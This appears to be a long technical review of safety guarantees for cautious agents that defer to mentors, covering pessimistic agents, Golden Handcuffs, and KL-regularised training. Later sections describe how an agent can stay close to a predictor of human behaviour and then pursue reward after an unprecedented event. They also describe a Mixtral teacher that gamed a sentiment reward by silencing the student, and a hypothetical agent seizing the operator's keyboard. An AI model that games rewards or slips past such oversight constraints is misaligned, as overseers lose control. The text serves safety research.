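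The mentor's skill has little effect on the bound. If the mentor is 16 times less likely to take an optimal action, the bound at most doubles. The number of hypotheses, N, matters much more. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts about the plant give about a thousand hypotheses, which makes N⁶ about 10^18. Leaving aside C, the bound then stays above 1, and so gives no information, until the planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps exceeds 10^18. The agent may do far better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show how much better.

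The number of states doesn't appear in Kosoy's bound as the theorem states it, although Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as growing linearly with that number.

Because the benchmark is the best policy, the agent can eventually perform much better than its mentor. For example, an engineer who chooses the best setting 5 per cent of the time and a safe one otherwise can teach the agent enough to choose the best setting almost every time.

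### Payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe

Kosoy's agent has to keep a weight for every hypothesis, which is impractical when there are very many. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues drop the hypotheses about the environment. At each step t, the agent receives an input x_t, such as a set of instrument readings, and either chooses an action y_t or defers to a mentor who follows a fixed policy. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Over T steps, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product

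μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Most online learning theory judges a learner by the sum of its payoffs, and the learner succeeds if its average shortfall per step goes to zero. That standard is too weak when each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, because an average payoff of 0.999 over 5,000 steps leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's on the same inputs, and they require total regret to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The number of deferrals to the mentor must also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

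The agent never sees a payoff, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All its feedback comes from watching what the mentor does when it defers. To draw conclusions about new inputs, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

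For the current input x, the payoff from doing what the mentor would do now and the payoff from doing what the mentor would do in the other situation, x′, differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. If temperature were the only input and L were 0.001 per degree, copying what the engineer did two degrees away would add at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe on that step.

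Whether this is reasonable depends on how distance is measured. The 2025 sequel gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to find the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant one on which it has already deferred, but it doesn't need to know L or how the measure works.

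### Why local generalisation isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. For any algorithm that defers on a vanishing fraction of steps, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in the worst case the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

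The proof uses inputs drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which could stand for the plant's temperature range, and divides that interval into narrow bands. In each band, a coin flip decides which of two valve settings is safe throughout. The other setting is safe at the edges of the band but slightly risky in the middle. The mentor knows the right setting for every band, but seeing the mentor act in one band reveals nothing about the right settings in the others.

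If an agent defers 1,000 times in a million steps, with 10,000 bands and L = 1, it never defers in at least nine-tenths of the bands. It has to guess in those bands, so it chooses the wrong setting on roughly 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice adds, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

There must be enough bands that the agent never defers in most of them, but not so many that mistakes become harmless. With one band per step, the agent could be wrong every time and still avoid catastrophe with probability at least about e^(−1/2), or 61 per cent.

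### Mentors whose policies the agent can learn

The mentor in this construction follows no pattern, but most engineers do. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. This assumption can be stated using the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. For example, an engineer might open a cooling valve whenever the temperature exceeds some fixed threshold. The class of such policies has VC dimension 1, because no threshold opens the valve at the lower of two temperatures and leaves it closed at the higher.

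The theorem covers classes with finite VC dimension if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. It also covers arbitrary inputs if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes an opponent can force by choosing the inputs one at a time. The threshold class has infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theorem doesn't cover it for arbitrary inputs.

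The algorithm combines two methods. On a random fraction of steps, the agent defers in order to learn, and lowers the weight of policies that would have chosen differently from the mentor. This method is a version of a standard algorithm called Hedge, and keeps the number of mistakes small. On the remaining steps, the agent picks a policy according to the weights and checks the action it recommends against past inputs. It considers only inputs where it deferred because they were unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If even the most similar of these is too different from the current input, the agent defers. Because of local generalisation, this limits the harm from each mistake.

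With a single input such as temperature, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes over T steps grows as T^(1/3), while the regret from each mistake shrinks as T^(−2/3). Over a million steps, the agent makes 100 mistakes that each add 0.0001, for a total regret of 0.01. Over a billion steps, it makes 1,000 mistakes that each add 0.000001, for a total of 0.001. The total can fall as the run gets longer because the agent knows T from the start and sets a stricter standard of familiarity for longer runs. With n inputs, the total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)).

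The theorem doesn't require the mentor to be optimal or even safe. But if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe eventually, the agent is too, and low regret then gives little assurance of safety. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Earning reward as well

An agent that permanently shuts down the plant might avoid every catastrophe but still be useless. The first paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible, nobody resets it, and deferrals become rare. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues show that it can in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states.

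The guarantees for these agents compare the total reward of two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the agent wrecks the plant on the first day and the mentor would have kept it running, every later day counts against the agent. The limit theorems for Mentee and the pessimistic agent do not count this loss.

The algorithm stays the same, but a new proof shows that any algorithm with the earlier kind of guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the catastrophe bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. The bound then implies that the agent and the mentor visit similar enough states that the difference has little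 effect on reward.

The regret has two parts: how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in the agent's own states. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret, if that regret is defined by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them. For states with n dimensions, this bound grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret per step goes to zero, but very slowly when n is large.

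Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to know the exact distances between states, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. The agent must also observe the whole state and know the class that contains the mentor's policy.

Both of these algorithms learn by predicting the mentor. In the sequel, the agent could observe its rewards, but the algorithm ignores them. The agent has no information that would help it outperform the mentor, though the theorems don't rule this out. Kosoy's agent can try to outperform its mentor because it knows which states give high rewards. But its mentor has to avoid every trap, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to have flaws and the agent to copy them.

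### Replacing the mentor with a safe default

A mentor may be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain, for a reward of exactly 0, or commit to an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, and similar inputs give similar rewards.

Some caution is provably essential. If inputs can be so extreme that their average distance from the familiar is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. But caution can't always succeed, because if every input is very unfamiliar, the agent can't find out whether committing is good or disastrous without trying it. Between these cases, an agent can commit only near familiar inputs and stop committing wherever the evidence already shows harm. Its average regret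 then goes to zero when the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution.

This works only where doing nothing is safe. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a reactor that needs constant cooling cannot simply be left alone, so somebody has to know what to do. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) also doesn't use a mentor, but its learning methods require knowing in advance which states each action can lead to.

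### How the guarantees compare

The pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents have safety theorems that are separate from the performance benchmarks in this table, and the requirements on their mentors come from those theorems.

| Work | Benchmark | Demand on the mentor | How the agent decides to defer | Does the theorem allow the agent to exceed the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter (pessimistic agent) | The mentor's policy from the current history, in the limit | Never causes the event that the designers want to prevent | Defers if the mentor's sampled value beats its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0 | Yes; the mentor sets only a lower limit |
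| Ebtekar and Cohen (Golden Handcuffs) | The best mentor's policy from the current history | No mentor causes the event | Defers if its best expected value is −1 or less, and at random times that become rarer | Yes; the best mentor sets only a lower limit |
| Kosoy | The best possible policy from the starting state | Never lowers long-run value, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε, under every hypothesis | Defers if, under any surviving hypothesis, the mentor would never take the planned action | Yes; with a long enough horizon, it must exceed any mentor who stays clearly below the best policy |
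| Plaut and colleagues, *Avoiding Catastrophe* | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the same inputs | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class, with local generalisation | Defers at random, and when the input is unfamiliar | Yes, but the agent learns only to predict the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning* | The mentor's total reward from the same starting state | The same, with local generalisation for the effects of actions | The same | Yes, but the agent ignores its rewards and learns only to predict the mentor |
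| Liaw and Plaut | The better of committing and abstaining on each input | No mentor, but abstaining must always be safe | Abstains when the input is too unfamiliar or the evidence shows harm | Doesn't apply |

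## Whether the agent is held to the mentor's level

In every design with a mentor, the performance theorem allows the agent to do better than the mentor. But an agent that also has to satisfy a safety theorem may have less freedom to do so.

A performance theorem guarantees a minimum level of performance, usually the mentor's. A safety theorem guarantees that the agent won't cause certain events. If the agent can't outperform the mentor without causing one of those events, the safety theorem also limits the agent to the mentor's level.

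The maximum is clearest in Cohen and Hutter's result that a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly never takes an action its mentor would never take. Such an agent can do no better than the best policy that uses only actions the mentor sometimes takes. If the mentor is an engineer who runs the reactor at 175 or 180 degrees more or less at random, the agent has some room to improve. But if the engineer always follows the same written procedure, the agent has to copy it, so the minimum and maximum are the same.

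Variety in the mentor's behaviour is therefore useful to the agent. Several mentors with different habits would allow it even more actions, because Ebtekar and Cohen's version of the result rules out only actions that none of the mentors would take. Both versions apply only if a fairly simple program can work out what the mentors would never do, and it seems doubtful that one could for human mentors. Real engineers also make mistakes, so this maximum may not restrict the agent much in practice, and the theorems about unprecedented events probably matter more.

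### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter use a coin-flip example to show that even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't become indistinguishable from its mentor. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, so a mentor who flips a fair coin averages 0.75. For any level of pessimism β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

The proof relies on the minimum. In the limit, the value of the agent's policy can't fall below 0.75 by any fixed margin, even at moments when the agent is about to play tails. Suppose that, counting from one of those moments, heads never pulls ahead of tails. Early rewards count for more than late ones, so the best the agent could do is alternate: tails, heads, tails, heads. But this sequence begins with the worse action, so its value is slightly too low:

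1/2 + γ/(2(1 + γ)) < 3/4

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the left-hand side is about 0.7487. Heads must therefore pull ahead soon after each such moment.

The guaranteed advantage is tiny. At γ = 0.99, the agent has to play heads more often than tails within 734 steps, so heads makes up at least 50.07 per cent of its plays in the long run. Its average reward is then at least 0.7503, compared with the mentor's 0.75. An agent that had worked out the rewards would presumably play heads almost every time, but the theorem doesn't show this.

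The minimum and the maximum also seem to conflict in this example. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the actions come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent sure of the bias. If the mentor chose every action, E would have at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever happening. With the agent, E is certain to happen eventually if the bias the observer considers is small enough. But a program can easily recognise E, so for β close enough to 1 the precedent theorem implies that the agent almost certainly won't be the first to cause it.

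Cohen and Hutter don't say so, but their two theorems can both hold only if the mentor causes E. The agent's choices bring the record to a point where one more heads would convince the observer, and the mentor then happens to flip heads. The agent can therefore get past the maximum with the mentor's unwitting help. This is bad for safety because a mentor who would almost never cause E alone becomes almost certain to cause it when working with the agent.

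### When success is unprecedented

A more serious limit, which Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge, is that the Golden Handcuffs agent is barred from superhuman outcomes because it doesn't distinguish between good and bad novelty.

Suppose no engineer has ever got the plant's yield above 94 per cent. A very short program can recognise when the yield first passes 95 per cent. If L, the size of the loss the agent believes possible, is large enough to cover this event, the safety trigger fires as soon as it happens and a mentor takes over. An agent that predicts this will usually prefer to stay at 94 per cent, where it expects high rewards to continue.

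The restriction has two gaps. It weakens once there are precedents, so if an engineer or a lucky batch of feedstock takes the yield past 95 per cent often enough, the agent can eventually do so too. It also doesn't cover achievements that only a very long program could recognise, but then it doesn't cover disasters of the same complexity either, and the designers can't raise L to cover more disasters without also covering more achievements. Achievements with a clear numerical score, such as a record yield, are among the easiest for a program to recognise, so they are among the first that the restriction blocks.

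Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or adventurous mentors might help, if someone could formally verify that they were safe.

### Patterns that people miss

Cohen and Hutter would like their agent to do much better than some mentors, because otherwise it would have little advantage over a program that imitates them, but they can't prove that it will. The only stronger performance guarantee they know of for such general environments is asymptotic optimality, which forces an agent to try everything.

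Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore informal. An agent with no pessimism would be close to optimal given its beliefs. People don't seem to act optimally, so this agent should do much better than people on most tasks. If performance doesn't drop suddenly as pessimism rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than people. It could use patterns that Cohen and Hutter think people often miss, since, as a rough guide, an agent with β at 0.99 can act on anything it is more than 99 per cent sure of.

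The assumption about sudden drops is questionable. In the reactor example, raising β from 0.95 to 0.97 made the agent give up the hotter plan. Such drops might average out over thousands of decisions, but they might not if most of the agent's advantage comes from a few large ones. The 99 per cent figure is also only an illustration. If safety requires β to be much closer to 1, the agent can rely only on patterns that are almost certain, and people presumably miss fewer of those.

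Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that an AI system could avoid catastrophe by not doing drastic things in new situations, and thought people underrated this point. But he compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Neither method takes account of what people value, and he said it wasn't clear that such a method could be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. A pessimistic agent that people could trust might end up deferring all the time.

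Cohen had already conceded much of this, writing that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could be confident in, and that the agent might never become particularly superhuman.

The theorems answer the most extreme version of Shah's objection, because the probability of deferring goes to zero whatever β is, and the agent also beats its mentor in the coin-flip example. But these results are about the limit, so they are compatible with an agent that defers for centuries and then does 0.05 per cent better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect a useful advantage, which is plausible but rests on a guess about how much people overlook.

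### Which kinds of superhuman performance survive

The objection is weak when an agent only chooses better among familiar actions than its mentor does. The coin-flip theorem proves that a pessimistic agent can do this, and Kosoy's regret bound allows an even larger advantage.

A cautious enough agent mostly won't take actions that no human would take. For example, a short program could recognise the moment when two particular valves are first open together, so the agent won't open both until a mentor has. It could still be the first to take an action if the action were new in some way that took a very long program to describe.

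New plans made from familiar actions are the difficult case. The precedent theorems apply to whole histories, so they can cover the twelve-step valve sequence even if engineers turn each valve every day. They also cover an excellent month-long production schedule that a short program could identify as new. But if a schedule's novelty is too complex for the theorems to cover, the agent is free to use it, and it could be both superhuman and harmful.

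Kosoy's agent checks one action at a time. Kosoy assumes that none of the mentor's possible actions lowers the best long-run value, so no sequence of them can lower it either, and the agent can combine them freely. Real habits can't be combined freely unless the agent takes account of everything they depend on. For example, an engineer might drain a tank on some nights and close its vent on others, but never drain it with the vent closed, because the tank would collapse. An agent that had learned how often engineers do each, but didn't take the vent into account, could drain the tank while the vent was closed.

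A plan can also be extremely unusual even if none of its steps is. If an engineer would take each of 100 steps with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of the engineer taking all of them is 1 in 10^100. A check on the probability of each step would allow this plan, but a check on the probability of the whole plan would block it.

### Staying statistically close to a human

Developers of language models can measure how unusual a whole course of behaviour is. They first train a model to predict human text. They then train it to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described this method as the one behind all cutting-edge language models at the time.

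The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It depends on the ratio of the probability that the agent gives a course of action to the probability that the base policy gives it. The KL divergence is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over what the agent does. It measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the agent, not the base policy, was choosing the actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

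*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under the penalty. Its probability for each output is the base policy's probability multiplied by e^(R/c), where R is the output's reward and c is the weight of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. An output with a probability of zero stays at zero, but any other output can become much more likely. If c is 0.1 and one output earns a reward of 1 while another earns 0, the odds of the first against the second are e^10, or about 22,000, times what they were under the base policy.

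If the base policy were the engineer's actual policy and the designers allowed a total divergence of 10 nats, the agent could imagine 22,000 shifts as the engineer might work them, pick the best and carry it out. The agent would be superhuman to a limited extent, and it still couldn't do anything the engineer would never do. But it could do something harmful that the engineer does once in 22,000 shifts, if that earned a high reward.

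In practice, the base policy is only a predictor of what people do, and Cohen and colleagues show that this makes a large difference. Suppose engineers never disable a certain alarm, but the predictor, which has limited data, gives disabling it a probability of one in a thousand. The predictor is still a very good model of the engineers. An agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the engineers, because it sometimes disables the alarm and they never do.

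Their main theorem shows how a reward-maximising agent can exploit such errors. It concerns a Bayesian predictor that treats every program as a possible explanation of human behaviour. Let E be an event that hasn't happened yet, such as the plant's clock passing two million minutes. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every hypothesis about how the engineers behave, the predictor has a second version. It makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that the engineers will do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
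2. No data from before E can distinguish the two versions, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
3. The second version needs a slightly longer program, which has to recognise E, calculate the reward and search for a good policy. Its weight is therefore lower, but only by a factor that depends on those extra bits.
4. An agent can act like an engineer until E and then pursue reward almost without restraint. Its total divergence from the predictor stays below a limit set by the extra bits, however long it continues.

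The proof of the precedent theorem also relies on uncertainty about what happens after E, but there the uncertainty makes the agent cautious, because it can't rule out that rewards will collapse. Here, the predictor can't rule out that people would behave completely differently after E, so an agent that behaves completely differently after E still counts as close to human.

More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, which raises the penalty for switching. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

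Total variation distance, which depends on differences between probabilities instead of their ratios, performs worse than KL divergence. If the designers limit this distance, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Limiting KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base policy.

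### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral was the base policy for the teacher and also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

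A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it either stopped the agent from learning at all or became too small to matter once the agent had found a high-reward strategy. The researchers instead built a network that couldn't exceed a set total divergence over a conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because the agent learned to get much less reward than in the others.

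The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so a silent conversation brings a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish the silence, and maintaining it then used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget trying to keep the student silent and succeeded only some of the time.

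Once the teacher had said nothing several times in a row, further silence used little of the divergence budget, because a good predictor such as Mixtral assigns high probability to a pattern continuing. The later silences look human only given the history that the agent created. With the same total budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

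The researchers used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of conversations. It rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of pairs and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82.3 per cent.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour routine if the base policy shows it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent probably diverged more from real people than from the model of them, as the theory predicts.

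The experiment supports a narrower claim than the theorem. It shows that an agent can stay close to a predictor of human text while doing something that people would hardly ever do. The agent's strategy was to stay silent, which is neither superhuman nor dangerous. Silence is a simple strategy, but that doesn't show that high-reward strategies are simple in general. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify that part of the theory, and that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. There were only six usable runs, all with the same task.

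A commenter on the LessWrong post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested requiring behaviour to look normal at every scale, from single tokens to a high-level summary of the whole text. This might catch a silent teacher, whose conversations would have very odd summaries. The commenter noted that someone would need to test whether odd text also gets low-probability summaries. A predictor of summaries would presumably have the same trouble ruling out things it had never seen.

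Cohen and colleagues prefer to make the predictor itself pessimistic. Their proposed predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about the human assigns. If the true hypothesis is among them, this probability is never higher than the human's real probability of taking the action. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic predictor is therefore also within 10 nats of the human, and gives zero probability to anything the human would never do. When the leading hypotheses disagree, the predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent can ask for help with the remaining probability.

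This limits the agent to a maximum that depends on what people actually do. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but nothing close to the best possible. They don't yet know how to build a practical version. Several ordinary models might together stand in for the leading hypotheses, but where a catastrophe is possible, the researchers are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

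## How much asking and waiting the guarantees allow

The designers of a cautious agent must choose how strict to make it by setting a parameter, β for the pessimistic agent or L for Golden Handcuffs. The safety theorems hold however strict the setting is, and the agent still eventually matches its mentor. How long the mentor must stay in control before then depends on the setting. The published formulas allow some estimates, but most of these are bounds rather than predictions.

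### Scheduled handovers

The random handovers in Golden Handcuffs are an exception, because their frequency is part of the design. At step 10^9, an agent acting alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of handing over to the mentor, and each handover lasts ln(10^9)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With the discount factor γ at 0.999, that is about 3,450 steps. The agent therefore acts alone for about 1,000 steps between handovers, and the mentor acts about 78 per cent of the time.

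The plant's agent acts once a minute, and at that pace 10^9 steps take 1,900 years. These are the mentor's shares of the work at that point and after one year, leaving out any deferrals for safety:

| Discount factor γ | Planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Mentor's share after one year | Mentor's share at step 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 minutes | 21% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 100 minutes | 73% | 26% |
| 0.999 | about 17 hours | 96% | 78% |

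Acting more often doesn't speed this up. If the agent acted every second and still planned 100 minutes ahead, γ would have to be much closer to 1, and the mentor's share after a year would rise from 73 to 98 per cent.

A designer could make the handovers shorter or rarer, but Ebtekar and Cohen proved their rate of convergence for this schedule.

No such table is possible for the pessimistic agent, because Cohen and Hutter prove that its probability of deferring goes to zero but not how fast. For example, a probability of 1/ln t at step t would satisfy the theorem, but it would still be almost 5 per cent at step 10^9.

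### What a large L does to the bounds

L must be at least 2^(K(E)+C) to stop the optimising policy from being the first to cause an event E, where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. If K(E) + C is 100 bits, L must be about 1.3 × 10^30. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, which is a low estimate for a program that recognises an industrial disaster.

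The bound on safety deferrals is L/(1 − γ)·ln(1/w(μ)). If γ is 0.99 and the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−1000), the bound allows about 9 × 10^34 deferrals. For comparison, the universe is about 7 × 10^15 minutes old. An agent could defer at every step for the whole life of the plant and stay well within the bound.

The performance bound also becomes trivial. It limits the sum of squared shortfalls against the best mentor, but no shortfall exceeds 1, so that sum can't exceed the number of steps T. One term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²·T^(2/3), which is larger than T until T passes 216(L + 1)^6. When L is 1.3 × 10^30, that threshold is about 9 × 10^182 steps. Even when L is 99, as in the earlier reactor example, it is about 2 × 10^14 steps, or 410 million years at one step a minute.

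An agent can perform well even when the bound is empty. With only one mentor, an agent that defers at every step has a shortfall of exactly zero. It is more useful to ask when the agent can start to act alone.

### A minimum wait

The optimising policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n·log²(n + 1) is greater than L·2^(−K(E)−C). If L is 1,000 times the threshold for E, the right-hand side is 1,000. With logarithms to base 2, the left-hand side is 977 at n = 36 and 1,019 at n = 37, so mentors must have caused the first 36 occurrences of E before the optimising policy can cause one.

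This rule covers even harmless events, including the event that an action has just been taken, which needs only a very short program. Since that event happens at every step, its nth occurrence is step n. The rule therefore sets an earliest step at which the optimising policy can act at all, a consequence that Ebtekar and Cohen don't draw out.

If L is exactly at the threshold for a disaster E, the unknown constant C cancels out. What remains is the number of bits by which the program for E is longer than the program for "an action has just been taken":

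| Extra bits needed to recognise E | Earliest step at which the agent can act alone | Time at one step a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 6,500 | 4.5 days |
| 30 | about 2.4 million | 4.5 years |
| 40 | about 1.2 billion | 2,300 years |
| 100 | about 1.7 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^20 years |

The agent can act alone only once specifying the current step takes about as many bits as recognising the disaster. Until then, a mentor takes every step. This is because in some world-models, every reward is −L from a particular step onwards, for no reason except that the step has arrived. Early steps take few bits to specify, so these models have enough weight to make the agent defer to the mentor when L is large.

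This minimum is a much bigger problem for the design than the empty bounds, because better proofs can't remove it, though a different prior might. For example, designers could exclude world-models in which disaster depends only on the date, but they would then need a new safety proof. They could also replace waiting with logs of the mentor's past work, if the agent can treat those logs as its own history. Ten years of minute-by-minute logs would cover about 31 extra bits.

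### How close β must be to 1

The probability that the pessimistic agent is the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of μ_E, the world-model in which E ends all reward. If w is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), a bound of 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be about 8 × 10^(−33), which means β starts with 32 nines after the decimal point.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would do better than people. At that setting, the safety bound guarantees nothing about any event whose μ_E has a prior weight below 1 per cent, which presumably includes any disaster worth worrying about. Their argument for usefulness therefore applies to a very different agent from the one their safety argument covers.

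Extra nines in β are less of a burden than they look when evidence can rule out rival theories. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the truth and one rival theory, and each new observation is half as likely under the rival as under the truth. The rival drops out of the top set after 7 observations at β = 0.99, and after 107 when β has 32 nines. Extreme pessimism mainly preserves doubts that no past observation bears on, such as what happens above 200 degrees in a plant that has never been that hot.

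Some of those doubts concern the date, so the pessimistic agent may also face a long minimum wait. Reaching step n counts as an event under the precedent theorem, and each new step is unprecedented. If the prior favours short programs, the mentor will almost certainly have to take each step n while the model in which reward ends at that step has a weight well above 1 − β.

### Why designers can't be sure of the setting

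K(E) is incomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that recognises E requires knowing what every shorter program does, including those that run for a very long time and may never stop. The constant C depends on the universal machine, the abstract computer for which all these programs are written. C includes the length of a fixed program that runs a world-model alongside a second program and sets every reward to −L once the second program halts.

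Designers could work around both problems for a disaster they could describe. They could choose a machine, write the program for C and a program that recognises E, and count the bits. Both counts would be upper limits, which is enough for safety because a higher L protects against more. But these agents are appealing mainly because they also avoid disasters nobody has described, and designers would have no program to measure for those.

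If designers underestimate the total by 10 bits, which is little more than one character of text, L is about a thousand times too small and the guarantee for E no longer holds. If they overestimate it by the same amount, L is about a thousand times larger than necessary and the minimum wait grows by a factor of several hundred.

Designers also can't find the right value of L by raising it until the disasters stop. They could test the agent on harmless events, for example by checking whether it leaves a newly installed lamp switched off until a mentor has used it. That would provide evidence about events as simple as switching on a lamp, but a fault that develops over months could be far more complex.

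### What training by the mentor changes

The pessimistic agent's safety bound weakens when the true environment has a tiny prior weight. As a partial remedy, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take the first N actions, then using the agent's updated beliefs as its new prior. By then the true environment could have a large weight.

Training could make the requirement on β much weaker. Suppose that, of the 100 bits behind μ_E, 80 are for the true environment and 20 are for the event. If training brings the weight of the true environment close to 1, a 1 per cent bound requires 1 − β to be only about 10^(−8), instead of 8 × 10^(−33).

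Training can't help with the other 20 bits, because the ratio of μ_E's weight to μ's stays at c_E until E happens. That ratio depends on how much code must be added to a program for the true environment to make it recognise E. The addition could be shorter than it seems, because it may be able to reuse the plant's physics, which the program already contains, if the limit on computing time allows.

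In Golden Handcuffs, neither the threshold for L nor the minimum wait depends on the weight of the true environment. Time under the mentor's control counts towards the wait but doesn't shorten it.

### Whether an approximation could do better

A practical agent might need far less caution than the theorems require. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example in which an operator types in the agent's rewards. In one world-model, reward depends on how satisfied the operator is. In another, it depends only on which keys are pressed, so seizing the keyboard seems to offer high reward. If β is large enough for the top set to include both models, the agent values seizing the keyboard at no more than its value under the first model, which is presumably low. If the first model has a weight of 5 per cent, any β of at least 0.95 is enough. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that this settles the matter, and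 they call for more rigour in reassuring arguments of this kind.

They also hope that tractable approximations will preserve the theorems' results in practice. Cohen has suggested replacing the search for the worst case with an adversary, a program that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. The agent's caution would then depend on how well the adversary finds such models, so β and L would no longer measure it. The minimum wait might disappear if none of the models involved the date, and the agent might lose its protection against strange events that the models left out.

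Experiments could show whether a useful middle setting exists, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that their design needs them, but very few have been done. *Pessimistic Agents*, a public code repository with five contributors, approximates the 2020 agent. Instead of a set of world-models, it keeps a range of estimates of the reward each action will lead to, and it plans with a low one. The contributors report the expected behaviour and safety results for a version with a finite table of states, which is much less general than the environments the theorems cover. They list the version for continuous environments as unfinished and the faithful Bayesian version as on hold.

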